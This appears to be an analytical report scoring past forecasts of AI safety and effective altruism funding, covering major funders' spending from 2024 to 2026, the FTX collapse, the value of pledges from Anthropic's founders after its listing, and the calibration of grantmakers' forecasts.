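The figures for Open Philanthropy differ even more. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* put its commitments for 2024 at $168 million, more than twice the reader's $80 million. The commitments cover technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training, events and other work that brings people into the field). Using this figure and the $34 million for Tallinn in the table would raise the five sources' total to about $221 million and the outcome ratio from 0.70 to 1.61.

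The higher ratio is also an unfair score, since the reader was not trying to predict all of Open Philanthropy's fieldbuilding grants. But someone who used the reader's table to decide whether the field had enough money would have underestimated funding from its largest donor, and McAleese's tally would have made the problem look worse.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's plan for 2024

The Long-Term Future Fund planned to spend $8.4 million in 2024, up from $6.67 million in 2023. McAleese expected this to include more than $5 million for AI safety. The later count put total spending at $5.4 million, including $4 million for AI safety. The outcome ratio for the whole plan is 0.64. The fund's spending appears to have fallen by 19% from 2023, rather than growing by 26% as planned.

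The $5.4 million may cover the wrong months. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fund paid out $5,363,105 over those eleven months, which rounds to the same figure. The report lists its payout date as 1 April 2024, so a count by date could have placed all of these grants in 2024, although most of the period fell in 2023. Manifund puts the fund's giving at around $5–6 million a year through 2024. That range gives a ratio between 0.60 and 0.71, so the plan was too high whichever figure is right.

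The plan depended on donors. In *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers explained that they were raising the money for their next six months of grants, and described what they would fund at different levels of income. Such a budget is partly a fundraising target. The fund had plenty of applicants, and the managers accepted 159 of the 825 applications they received in the eleven months. They recommended $6.29 million in grants, about $930,000 more than the fund paid out in the period.

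Outsiders were more optimistic than the managers. On Manifold, a play-money prediction site, the market *How many USD will the Long Term Future Fund (LTFF) pay out in 2024?* put the chance of more than $8 million at 57% and the chance of $4 million to $6 million at 18%. Its median was between $8 million and $10 million. This is weak evidence about what informed people thought, because very few people traded and the prices still hadn't adjusted after the year ended.

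The fund's giving fell much further in 2025, to 20 grants worth $1.2 million, a year before the managers closed it.

### The increase in 2025

Coefficient Giving's commitments roughly doubled from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its own figures, which use the same categories for both years. Manifund's bulletin lists $409 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025, or about $400 million in the mid-2026 version. Comparing that with McAleese's $63.6 million for 2024 would suggest more than sixfold growth.

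| Part of the apparent increase | Amount |
|---|---|
| Growth on Coefficient Giving's own figures | $183m |
| McAleese's narrower count for 2024 | $104m |
| Manifund's broader count for 2025 | $58m |
| **Total, from $63.6m to $409m** | **$345m** |

Slightly more than half of the increase was therefore real. The rest comes from incomplete records and wider definitions. McAleese used Open Philanthropy's grants database. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), warned that the database was becoming a less accurate picture of the organisation's work because it generally left out money that other donors gave on its advice. A commenter on Jacco's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* thought the database might be missing as much as half of Open Philanthropy's spending on catastrophic risks in 2025.

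Manifund added up everything listed under two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one for AI ($324.3 million) and one for opportunities across global catastrophic risks ($85 million). The second fund may include some work on risks other than AI. These totals keep changing. The catastrophic risks fund's figure for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks in autumn 2026, apparently because staff had moved grants to other years or categories.

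Most of the growth came from this one organisation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total fell from $41 million in 2024 to about $35 million in 2025. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), 86% of the 2025 money went to AI. But Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, grew. A staff member said it had directed over $60 million, more than twice its 2024 total. Longview had itself put the figure at over $50 million, and a later job advertisement gave a figure of over $75 million for all its causes.

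### Whether anyone predicted it

Nobody appears to have published a forecast of total spending in 2025 that came close. The best available trend, from McAleese's chart of the major funders, was an average increase of about $13 million a year, which would have taken the tally from $111 million in 2024 to about $124 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's commitments alone grew by 14 times that $13 million increase.

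The funder's own statements predicted the direction of its spending better than the amount. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) said that Open Philanthropy aimed to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks "over the next few years" if it found sufficiently cost-effective grants. Combined spending on AI and biosecurity doubled in one year, from $198 million in 2024 to $416 million in 2025. For 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety and had already committed more than $150 million to biosecurity by September. Together, these amounts are nearly six times the 2024 total.

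In March 2025, Berger wrote that the previous year's spending on technical safety had been too slow, and announced at least $40 million in new grants over the next few months, "potentially significantly more". Technical grants reached $157 million for the year, up from $46 million. Readers could have inferred that spending would be high in 2025, but not how high, because the announcement gave only a minimum and covered one programme. Tallinn also gave only a minimum in early 2025, when he pledged at least $10 million to that year's Survival and Flourishing Fund round, which recommended over $34 million.

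A year later Berger was more cautious, warning in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), dated 12 March, that AI giving might not "increase dramatically in 2026". He hoped it would, but some teams planned to focus on creating organisations that could absorb large sums in 2027 and 2028, which takes far more staff time per dollar granted. Two months later a colleague expected around $1 billion. In August the organisation committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025.

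Berger gave no probability, so the warning wasn't strictly wrong, but it shows how little even the head of the largest funder could predict about a year that had already begun. Coefficient Giving later attributed the expansion to shorter expected timelines for transformative AI, faster grant approval, and a wish to prepare the field for new donors.

### Expectations for 2026

Manifund's bulletin included an expected total for 2026 from the start. The table below compares the mid-2026 and 1 November figures for the ten funders that have a figure in both versions.

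| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026, mid-year | Expected for 2026, 1 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | $1,000m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | $200m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | $250m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20m | $45m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | $20m |
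| Manifund | $6m | $6m | $8m |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4m | $11m |
| Long-Term Future Fund and successor | $1m | $3m | $4m |
| **Total** | **$551m** | **$1,783m** | **$1,702m** |

The total fell by less than 5%, but only because the changes to individual funders' figures largely cancelled out. Most of the total depends on four estimates, which Manifund derived in very different ways.

The figure for Coefficient Giving came from a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, in which Muehlhauser (2026) expected to move "in the neighborhood of $1 billion" to AI from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and more from other donors. Muehlhauser ran one of the grantmaking teams, so the prediction was close to a plan. In September, Coefficient Giving said it was on track to commit over $1 billion.

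The other public figures aren't quite consistent. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reported that Coefficient Giving would give away about $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, and that roughly half would go to global health charities that GiveWell recommends. The remaining $1 billion would have to cover biosecurity, farm animal welfare and everything else as well as AI. The inconsistency may arise because some figures are for commitments and others for payments. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety organisation. The 2017 article counted money when researchers spent it, and by that method much of the $1 billion would belong to 2027 and later.

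Manifund first estimated Longview's 2026 spending from a running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Manifund doubled this $177 million increase to cover the full year, but a few large grants in the spring could have inflated the estimate. It later used $200 million instead, the goal Longview had given in hiring materials. That may be too low, because if the website's total measured AI grants, Longview was already close to $200 million by June. Longview has since removed the hiring page and says only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

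The estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the least secure of the four. In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. It also planned to invest over $1 billion across all its programmes in the following year. Manifund settled on an estimate of $250 million. By 1 November the foundation had still not published a list of the AI resilience grants. Inside Philanthropy, a magazine, reported in late September that the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all programmes and approved agreements worth over $750 million. The estimate can therefore be correct only if AI resilience receives a large share of the approved money and the count includes agreements as well as payments.

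Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, said it would give "up to $100m" across its focus areas in 2026. Manifund counted the full $100 million as AI safety spending. The actual figure will probably be lower, because $100 million is the maximum and some of the money will go to animal welfare and other causes.

The clearest results so far come from the smaller funders, and nearly all of them exceeded mid-year expectations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had estimated $14 million to $28 million for its main round of 2026 but recommended $63.13 million, three times the midpoint of that range. Moskovitz had joined Tallinn as a second donor and provided $29.03 million, but Tallinn's $34.10 million alone would have exceeded the estimate. The largest surprise was the round's "Freedom" track, which received $31.22 million against an estimate of $2 million to $4 million. The main round also exceeded the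 fund's estimate of $20 million to $40 million for all its 2026 rounds combined, and results from three smaller rounds are still to come.

BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, began making grants on a large scale in 2026. By 1 November it had granted about $9.1 million that year, more than twice the $4 million expected for the full year. When Lightcone Commons, a new system for pooling donors' money, launched in July, its organisers expected $15 million to $25 million in the first round. By November they expected about $45 million, but they had not yet published the results.

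The mid-year list omitted the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors. By August, Astralis had raised over $60 million for 2026 and planned to reach about $100 million by the end of the year. Manifund has since added it to the list. As with McAleese's first list of organisations, an outsider's estimate for the whole field can be too low because the outsider hasn't heard of everyone in it.

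The $1 billion expectation will be hard to check even after 2026 ends. By mid-October, the public grant lists that Manifund used for Coefficient Giving showed only $287 million for 2026, less than the organisation said it had committed in August alone. The lists left out its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution. Repeating McAleese's method in January 2027 could therefore make the expectation look far too high even if Coefficient Giving commits the full $1 billion.

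## Predictions of sudden wealth: FTX and Anthropic

Twice since 2021, the AI safety community has expected much of its future money to come from people whose wealth was mostly shares in one young company. The first company was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. The second is Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. Most of the predictions covered effective altruism as a whole, because nobody knew how the new donors would divide their money between AI safety, global health and other causes.

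### The 2021 estimate

In July 2021, Benjamin Todd estimated in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism. The donors intended to give this money away, but much of it was still in company shares.

| Donors | Committed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | $22.5bn | 90% of Dustin Moskovitz's estimated wealth |
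| FTX's founders | $16.5bn | mostly Sam Bankman-Fried's estimated wealth |
| GiveWell's other donors | $3.3bn | present value of $100m a year |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | $2.0bn | guess |
| Founders Pledge (entrepreneurs) | $0.8bn | a quarter of the $3.1bn pledged |
| Giving What We Can (individual givers) | $0.5bn | a fifth of the $2.3bn pledged |
| Other medium-sized donors | $0.5bn | guess |
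| **Total** | **$46.1bn** | |

Todd made most of these estimates "off the top of my head" and thought the total could easily be wrong by $10 billion. He heavily discounted smaller donors' pledges, assuming for example that 80% of the money promised through Giving What We Can would never be given. He applied little or no discount to the two largest entries, which totaled $39 billion.

Committed funds had grown 4.6-fold from about $10 billion in 2015. That is about 29% a year over the six years to 2021, although Todd gave it as 37% a year over five years. FTX, which didn't exist in 2015, accounted for nearly half of the increase. Without it, the total would have grown by about 20% a year.

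Todd estimated that donors were giving away $420 million a year, about 1% of what they had committed, with 60% of it coming through Open Philanthropy. He had made that estimate in early 2020, using an average of Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019. Giving had grown from perhaps $160 million in 2015, or 21% a year.

The article contains four predictions that later figures can test. Two of them came from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts.

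| Prediction | Forecaster | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly giving keeps growing by about 21% | Todd | the next 5–10 years |
| Another donor of about $100m a year joins (more likely than not) | Todd | "the coming years" |
| Another donor on the scale of Good Ventures appears (50%) | Metaculus | within five years |
| Open Philanthropy gives more than $1bn a year (median forecast) | Metaculus | 2030 |

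### Yearly giving

Growth of 21% a year from $420 million in 2020 would have brought giving to about $1.09 billion in 2025. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) puts the actual total at around $2 billion, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. Moore, who works at Giving What We Can, collects figures from more than 70 organisations that raise or direct donations. Giving grew by an average of 37% a year, and the outcome ratio is 1.84.

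The score depends on the starting year. The prediction falls to $900 million if counted from 2021, when Todd published the article, and rises to about $1.6 billion if counted from 2018, the middle of the period he averaged for Open Philanthropy. The outcome was higher than predicted in every case.

Moore's count may also be broader than Todd's. It includes money for climate change, for instance, and Todd didn't list what he included under "everyone else". A narrower comparison uses only Open Philanthropy and GiveWell's other donors, who together supplied 80% of Todd's $420 million. Moore gives rounded figures for both and describes each as stable from 2022 to 2024.

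| Year | Predicted at 21% growth | Outcome | Outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $492m | about $850m | 1.73 |
| 2023 | $595m | about $850m | 1.43 |
| 2024 | $720m | about $850m | 1.18 |
| 2025 | $871m | about $1,490m | 1.71 |

The forecast was too low in all four years and wrong about the pattern of growth. Giving jumped by 2022, stayed flat for three years and then jumped again. If giving had stayed flat for one more year, the prediction for 2025 would have been almost exact, so how accurate the forecast looks depends heavily on the year in which it is checked.

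Incomplete data could have led to the opposite conclusion. The first version of Jacco's *Historical EA funding data* reported in 2025 that grantmaking had been falling steadily since 2022. Readers then supplied data on grants that Open Philanthropy had not yet published and on funders missing from the spreadsheet. Jacco added the data and withdrew the claim.

The Metaculus forecast of $1 billion a year was also too cautious. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reached about $1 billion in 2025, five years before the deadline. It now directs more money for donors other than Good Ventures, so Good Ventures' own giving might have fallen slightly short of $1 billion that year.

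AI safety probably did better than the average cause. Moore estimates that global catastrophic risks, a category that includes AI, received about 30% of the money in 2025, up from 20% in 2024, which would be an increase from roughly $240 million to $600 million.

### New large donors

Todd had inside information about the second prediction. The forum version of the 80,000 Hours article mentions a new donor who was "pushing ahead with plans" to give around $100 million a year to causes concerned with the long-term future. The $46 billion total did not include this donor.

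No such donor appears in the 2025 figures. Only three organisations in Moore's count moved more than $100 million that year: Coefficient Giving, GiveWell and Founders Pledge. Todd's table already included all three, and GiveWell and Founders Pledge combine money from many people. The Navigation Fund moved between $10 million and $100 million. Moore had no figures for a few funders, including Macroscopic, which could reach that level in 2026.

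The prediction had not clearly come true after more than four years, but it can't be marked wrong, because "the coming years" has no end date.

Metaculus' *Will there be another donor on the scale of 2020 Good Ventures* (2021) opened in June 2021 and is due to resolve on 1 January 2027. The combined forecast later stood at 40%, below the 50% that Todd reported. The earlier forecast will have a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the outcome, while the later one will score 0.16 if the answer is no and 0.36 if it is yes.

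The answer may depend on what counts as a donor. Anthropic's founders have pledged far more than Good Ventures had in 2020, but at the start of December 2026 they couldn't sell most of their shares. Open Philanthropy was giving about $240 million a year when the question opened. A founder who has promised billions but given little so far would match Good Ventures in wealth but not in donations.

### The FTX Future Fund

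Todd expected FTX's founders to give little at first, since they had no foundation and their money was hard to withdraw, and later to give hundreds of millions a year. Their large-scale giving started sooner than he expected. In February 2022 the FTX Future Fund (2022) announced that it would distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle give up to $1 billion. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried, with large contributions from three colleagues.

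The fund's main aim for the year was to test ways to give away money on a large scale. It wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and its interests included AI safety, pandemics, economic growth and relations between great powers. Its first open round attracted about 1,700 applications.

A commenter on the forum post *The funding conversation we left unfinished* estimated that the fund awarded roughly $150 million to $200 million in total. The fund had awarded about $32 million to AI safety by August 2022. Although this was a small part of its grants, it equaled 70% of the AI safety funding that McAleese counted from Open Philanthropy in all of 2023.

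| Measure of the plan | Amount | Outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $100m | 1.5–2.0 |
| Geometric mean of minimum and maximum | $316m | 0.47–0.63 |
| Maximum | $1,000m | 0.15–0.20 |

The fund therefore exceeded its minimum in less than a year. The maximum indicated how much money was available, so it would be unfair to treat it as a target, but a reader could easily have taken it as a sign of how much funding was coming.

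Recipients might not be able to keep all the money they were awarded, because FTX went bankrupt in November and the people handling the bankruptcy could demand some of the grants back. According to another commenter in the same discussion, some organisations returned money voluntarily and others as part of a settlement. Some of the largest grants had also gone to bioscience firms with no clear connection to effective altruism. AI safety researchers probably kept less than $32 million, but there seems to be no published figure.

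### The average and the single large risk

In the 80,000 Hours article, Todd warned that FTX's value "could easily fall 80%", either because markets crashed or because another exchange took its place. He thought a crash in technology shares and cryptocurrencies was fairly likely in the short term, and both did fall steeply in 2022. He also pointed out that the founders owned most of FTX, so the price would probably collapse if they tried to sell a large part of it.

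An 80% fall would have reduced committed funds from $46.1 billion to $32.9 billion. Losing all of the FTX money reduced them to $29.6 billion, a fall of 36%, not counting any change in the value of the other donors' shares. The warning was right about the size of the risk to within a few billion dollars.

Todd did not foresee the fraud. A market crash would have made the founders poorer without affecting past grants. Because Bankman-Fried had committed fraud, the collapse also endangered money that organisations had already received and damaged the reputation of the movement he had supported.

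A reasonable forecast of the total could still be a poor basis for planning. Suppose, for illustration, that FTX had a 20% chance of losing all its value, while the other donors' money was safe. The expected total would be $42.8 billion, only 7% below Todd's figure. But the actual total would be either $46.1 billion or $29.6 billion, so an organisation that planned for the average would be wrong in both cases.

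If ten unrelated donors held the same $16.5 billion in equal shares, each with a 20% chance of losing everything, the expected total would be the same. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the outcome typically falls from the average, would be $2.1 billion instead of $6.6 billion, and the chance of losing all $16.5 billion would be about one in ten million.

Todd came close to this argument in his advice to donors. He estimated that Ethereum and FTX shares were about five times as volatile as Facebook shares, so they accounted for most of the risk in the movement's combined wealth. He suggested that other donors hold investments that didn't rise and fall with those assets. Grantees had no equally simple protection. They could keep larger reserves or delay hiring, but some people had already changed careers because of the new money.

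In November 2021 Open Philanthropy tentatively planned to give another $500 million a year to GiveWell's recommendations in 2022 and 2023. A forum commenter later wrote that this growth did not happen, partly because of FTX's collapse. Open Philanthropy's total giving stayed at about $650 million a year, so it did not spend more overall to replace the lost FTX funding.

Yet total giving exceeded Todd's forecast. In 2021 donors were giving away only about 1% of what they had committed, so the remaining donors could give much more even after a third of the wealth had disappeared. A single ratio of actual to forecast giving would show that the forecast of average growth was too pessimistic, but it would hide the fact that many people who relied on one donor had been too optimistic.

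### Predictions that Anthropic would go public

The prospect of wealth from Anthropic started a similar discussion, this time with FTX as a warning. The opening post of one early forum thread, *Possible Anthropic billionaires*, suggested that donations to effective altruist causes could exceed $100 billion a year, depending on the company's value. One commenter thought it "pretty unlikely that Anthropic goes public at a time that matters", because advanced AI would probably kill everyone or transform the economy first, or else progress would stall and Anthropic would shrink or close.

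The same commenter thought it more likely that Anthropic would let employees sell shares privately, and would have been surprised if such a sale produced more than $1 billion for effective altruist causes. The commenter expected that the company would limit how much each person could sell, that the largest shareholders would probably keep their shares to show confidence, and that sellers would donate only part of the money. Anthropic later arranged a staff sale with buyers for $6 billion of shares. Donations would have exceeded $1 billion only if sellers gave away more than a sixth of that $6 billion, and no count of their giving appears to exist.

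Another commenter tried to calculate the donations when Anthropic was expected to raise money at a value of about $60 billion. The calculation assumed that founders and employees owned 30% of the company, that half of this was already theirs to keep, that 20% of them would donate, and that they would give away 20% of their shares over four years:

$60bn × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 / 4 = $90m a year

Anthropic also matches employees' donations. A one-to-one match of donated shares would raise the total to $180 million a year, and a three-to-one match would raise it to $360 million. The commenter thought the estimate was conservative. At Anthropic's later value of $1.5 trillion, the same assumptions give $2.25 billion a year before matching and up to $9 billion after it. This 25-fold increase comes entirely from the company's higher value, although people argued a great deal about how generous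 the employees would be.

By December 2025 many people expected Anthropic to list on the stock market. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* reported talk that the company might go public "sometime next year", which proved correct. One reader replied that expecting the money to arrive sounded like "wishful thinking". The reader argued that even if some employees became billionaires, they would probably set up their own foundations and give directly to charities they chose.

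Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, planned to give more right away because of the prospect of Anthropic donors, but listed three ways this prospect could fail. Anthropic could collapse, it could take a long time to go public with few chances for employees to sell shares before then, or the employees could want to fund different things.

The boldest guess from this period was "10 new OpenPhils in the next 2-6 years". Its author assumed that employees held 6% of a company valued at $350 billion, which is $21 billion in total, or an average of $7 million each. When a reader asked how the author had calculated the ten, the author said the number described how the change would feel and was not a precise estimate.

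The author offered an even bet that yearly giving to effective altruist causes would exceed $10 billion by the end of 2031, about ten times the largest year in Jacco's data. But that data was incomplete, and Moore's fuller count put giving at $2 billion in 2025. From there, giving would need to grow fivefold, or 31% a year for six years. It grew faster than that between 2020 and 2025. The reader thought 2031 was too far away to be interesting and proposed a bet ending in 2026.

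In April 2026 a forum post announced that Anthropic's listing was coming, possibly as soon as October. An Anthropic employee objected that nobody outside a small group in the finance team could know this, and that many companies prepare to list but never do. The employee agreed that the community should get ready but wrote that "counting on an IPO as a certainty is a mistake". The post's author accepted this and added a note citing a play-money market on Manifold, which put the chance of a listing within the next year at roughly 75%.

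### The listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the company sold 980 million new shares at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

The forecast of 75% therefore has a Brier score of 0.06. The employee's point was that a listing wasn't certain, which the listing doesn't refute. The commenter who called a listing in time to matter "pretty unlikely" made a worse forecast, unless advanced AI makes the money useless before anyone can spend it.

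Predictions of the listing date made in 2026 were good. The April post suggested October, which was about a month early. A later post that year predicted that Anthropic would list around December and that shareholders would very likely be free to sell by June 2027, which is close to the schedule Anthropic has since set.

### What the founders' pledges are worth

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The April post valued these pledges at $37.8 billion, based on the company's February valuation of $380 billion. A reader replied that traders speculating on Anthropic's value were already pricing it at $850 billion, which would make the pledges worth $85 billion. Later valuations used the number of shares in Anthropic's filing.

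| Date in 2026 | Basis | Value of the pledges |
|---|---|---|
| April | value of the company in February | $37.8bn |
| April | speculative market price | $85bn |
| October | last private share price | $79.4bn |
| 18 November | listing price of $83 | $112bn |
| 19 November | opening price of $111.50 | $151bn |
| 20 November | closing price of $88.91 | $120bn |
| 23 November | closing price of $87.64 | $118bn |

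*Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) made the October estimate, and *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) gives the $112 billion figure. The last three rows apply the same method to prices from the first days of trading. The pledges lost about $30 billion in value between the first trade and the end of the next day, roughly 15 times what the whole movement gave in 2025.

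At the listing price, the pledges were worth 2.96 times the April figure. The April post valued them at a known price and did not predict a future one, so the ratio reflects the change in price and is weak evidence of anyone's judgement. The company's value rose almost fourfold, but the pledges rose less because the founders together owned about 9.4% of the company after the listing, less than the 12.6% that the April post had assumed.

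The reader who suggested $85 billion also predicted that pledged or intended donations would total $100 billion to $200 billion, including those from employees and sympathetic investors. Canelakes cites an estimate by TechCrunch, a technology news site, that employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares and that Anthropic will add roughly $53 billion in matching shares, both valued at $95 a share. At the listing price, these shares are worth about $66 billion. Adding the founders' $112 billion gives $178 billion, which is within the reader's range even without counting investors.

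Anthropic has also created a Public Benefit Fund and given it 5% of its shares, worth $70 billion at the listing price. Nobody in these forum discussions seems to have predicted this. The fund brings the total to nearly $250 billion, but Anthropic still controls the fund's money, unlike the rest.

In 2021, Todd thought growth on this scale would be difficult. He wrote that once committed funds reached $60 billion, doubling them might require persuading someone as rich as Jeff Bezos, or around ten ordinary billionaires, to join. The Anthropic founders' pledges are worth nearly twice that extra $60 billion. Todd had considered how hard it would be to recruit people who were already rich, but some of the new donors had supported the movement long before they became rich. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed Giving What We Can's pledge as a student, according to Moore.

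### How much of the money will arrive

No one can yet score the most important predictions, because hardly any of the new money has reached charities. The founders' pledges are not legally binding. Anthropic's filing calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients. They have at least one reason to follow through, because each can give away up to 98% of the shares they held at the listing without losing their say in how the founders' controlling vote is used.

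The history of such promises is less encouraging. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe", though he saw reasons to expect AI's new donors to act with more urgency. If the founders kept their promises only as well as Todd expected members of Founders Pledge and Giving What We Can to keep theirs, the $112 billion would fall to between $22 billion and $28 billion. Todd's estimates were guesses about large groups, however, and seven people who have made a very public commitment may behave differently.

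Employees have pledged more than some sceptics expected. In one forum exchange, a commenter assumed that sympathetic employees would donate half of their wealth, for a total of $7.5 billion over 20 years. Another thought that 50% was ten times too high, because even people who take high-paying jobs to donate typically give about 5% of their income. Employees have now pledged $23 billion, three times the first commenter's total. But their shares are now worth much more, so they may have pledged a smaller percentage of their wealth than the first commenter assumed.

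The value of all these pledges also depends on one share price. Insiders hold billions of shares that they can't yet sell, and MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warns that this supply could lower the price over the next year. Todd had similarly noted that FTX's founders could not have sold much of their stake without lowering its value. Anthropic's shares, however, trade on a public market, and the company had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026.

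A fall in Anthropic's share price would affect several funders at once. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work in future. One forum commenter praised the grant but complained that it left the movement's two largest funders exposed to the same volatile source of money. Another thought that donors to AI safety already depended far too much on Anthropic and should sell most of their shares as soon as they could.

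Some recipients are being more careful than in 2022. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, is preparing for growth by securing more of the mobile phones its recipients need. Its chief executive described the mood as "cautious optimism".

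### When it will arrive and what it will fund

Most of Anthropic's shareholders must wait up to 180 days from 18 November, or until mid-May 2027, to sell their shares, though the restriction could end earlier, after the company reports its first-quarter results. The founders may have to wait a full year to sell most of theirs. Many employees also can't give away the bulk of their shares before spring 2027, so donations made in 2026 will include very little of this wealth.

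Charities may not receive the money promptly once the restrictions end. Donors can put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them an immediate tax deduction but has no deadline for passing the money on. Anthropic hasn't published a timetable for its own fund. But Adam Nash, who runs a company that provides donor-advised funds to Anthropic's employees, expects this generation to give more quickly than earlier ones. Employees who believe that AI will soon transform the world have a reason to give quickly.

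Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy across all causes. The estimate is hard to test because it measures intended giving, and donors need time to sell their shares and choose recipients before actual yearly giving can be compared with it.

The share going to AI safety is even less certain. ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its Public Benefit Fund might address the effects of AI on jobs, for example, but would not fund lobbying or political donations. Of the $440 million in company gifts so far that Canelakes lists, only the $40 million (9%) for a group that campaigns for AI safeguards is clearly related to AI safety. The rest is $200 million for research on AI and the labour market, $150 million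 for a fellowship that places people in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. But the founders and employees may give quite differently from the company.

One of the few numerical predictions is a guess in a forum post that 17% of the founders' wealth would go to good AI safety work. The author told readers not to rely on it. The table below shows how much money different percentages would provide if the founders gave away the full $112 billion at a steady rate and the share price did not change.

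| Period of giving | 5% to AI safety | 17% to AI safety | 50% to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $1.1bn a year | $3.8bn a year | $11.2bn a year |
| 10 years | $0.6bn a year | $1.9bn a year | $5.6bn a year |
| 20 years | $0.3bn a year | $1.0bn a year | $2.8bn a year |

The highest figure is 40 times the lowest, even though all the figures are based on the founders keeping their promises in full. Manifund's expected total for ten AI safety funders in 2026 was $1.7 billion. At the guess of 17%, the founders alone would add more than $1.7 billion a year if they gave everything away within ten years, but only a little over half that amount a year if they took twenty.

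How these predictions are later scored will also depend on what people count as AI safety. Several forum commenters expected Anthropic's donors to favour the kind of technical research AI companies already do, and to avoid campaigns to pause AI development. Someone who thinks such research does little to prevent disaster could conclude that the predictions had failed even if billions of dollars arrived.

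## How accurate grantmakers' forecasts about their grants have been

Few people who predicted the AI safety community's size or income said how confident they were. Open Philanthropy's grant investigators, who assess applicants and recommend grants, did so routinely. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, they began in early 2016 to record numerical probabilities for events that mattered to their decisions, so that they could later check their accuracy. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, published the results up to March 2022, when staff had made 2,850 forecasts across all their causes, from farm animal welfare to pandemics. Prieto doesn't score the AI safety forecasts separately.

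### From the write-up to the score

When an Open Philanthropy investigator recommends a grant, they write an internal document that sets out the case for it and any doubts. The document can include a table of forecasts, each with a probability, an event, a deadline and space to mark it later as true, false or not assessed. If the grant comes up for renewal, the investigator usually scores the forecasts while finding out how the first grant went. Otherwise, Open Philanthropy asks for scores after the deadlines have passed. Investigators can then see on a personal dashboard how often the events they forecast happened at each level of confidence.

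Each write-up contained three to eight forecasts, and the number was similar across causes. Many forecasts were about the grantee's growth. One investigator gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by the start of 2018. Another gave a 60% chance that a grantee would hire analysts and support staff within three months, and two or three senior associates and a communications person within six to nine months. The second forecast is awkward to score because a grantee that made every hire except the communications person would have done most of what the investigator expected, but the forecast would be false.

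Other forecasts were about the funder's own decisions, such as an 80% chance that "we will want to renew" a grant. An investigator who makes such a forecast also has a say in whether it comes true.

Putting numbers on forecasts was meant to make communication clearer, because an investigator who writes that success "seems likely" could mean 55% or 90%. But the early forecasts weren't always easy to check. Muehlhauser (2016) wrote in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* that staff were encouraging predictions "without putting much effort into ensuring their later measurability".

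### The results up to March 2022

Of the 2,850 forecasts, 1,345 were ready for scoring and investigators had marked 743 as true or false. The predicted event happened in 382 of those 743 cases, a base rate of 51%.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
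| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
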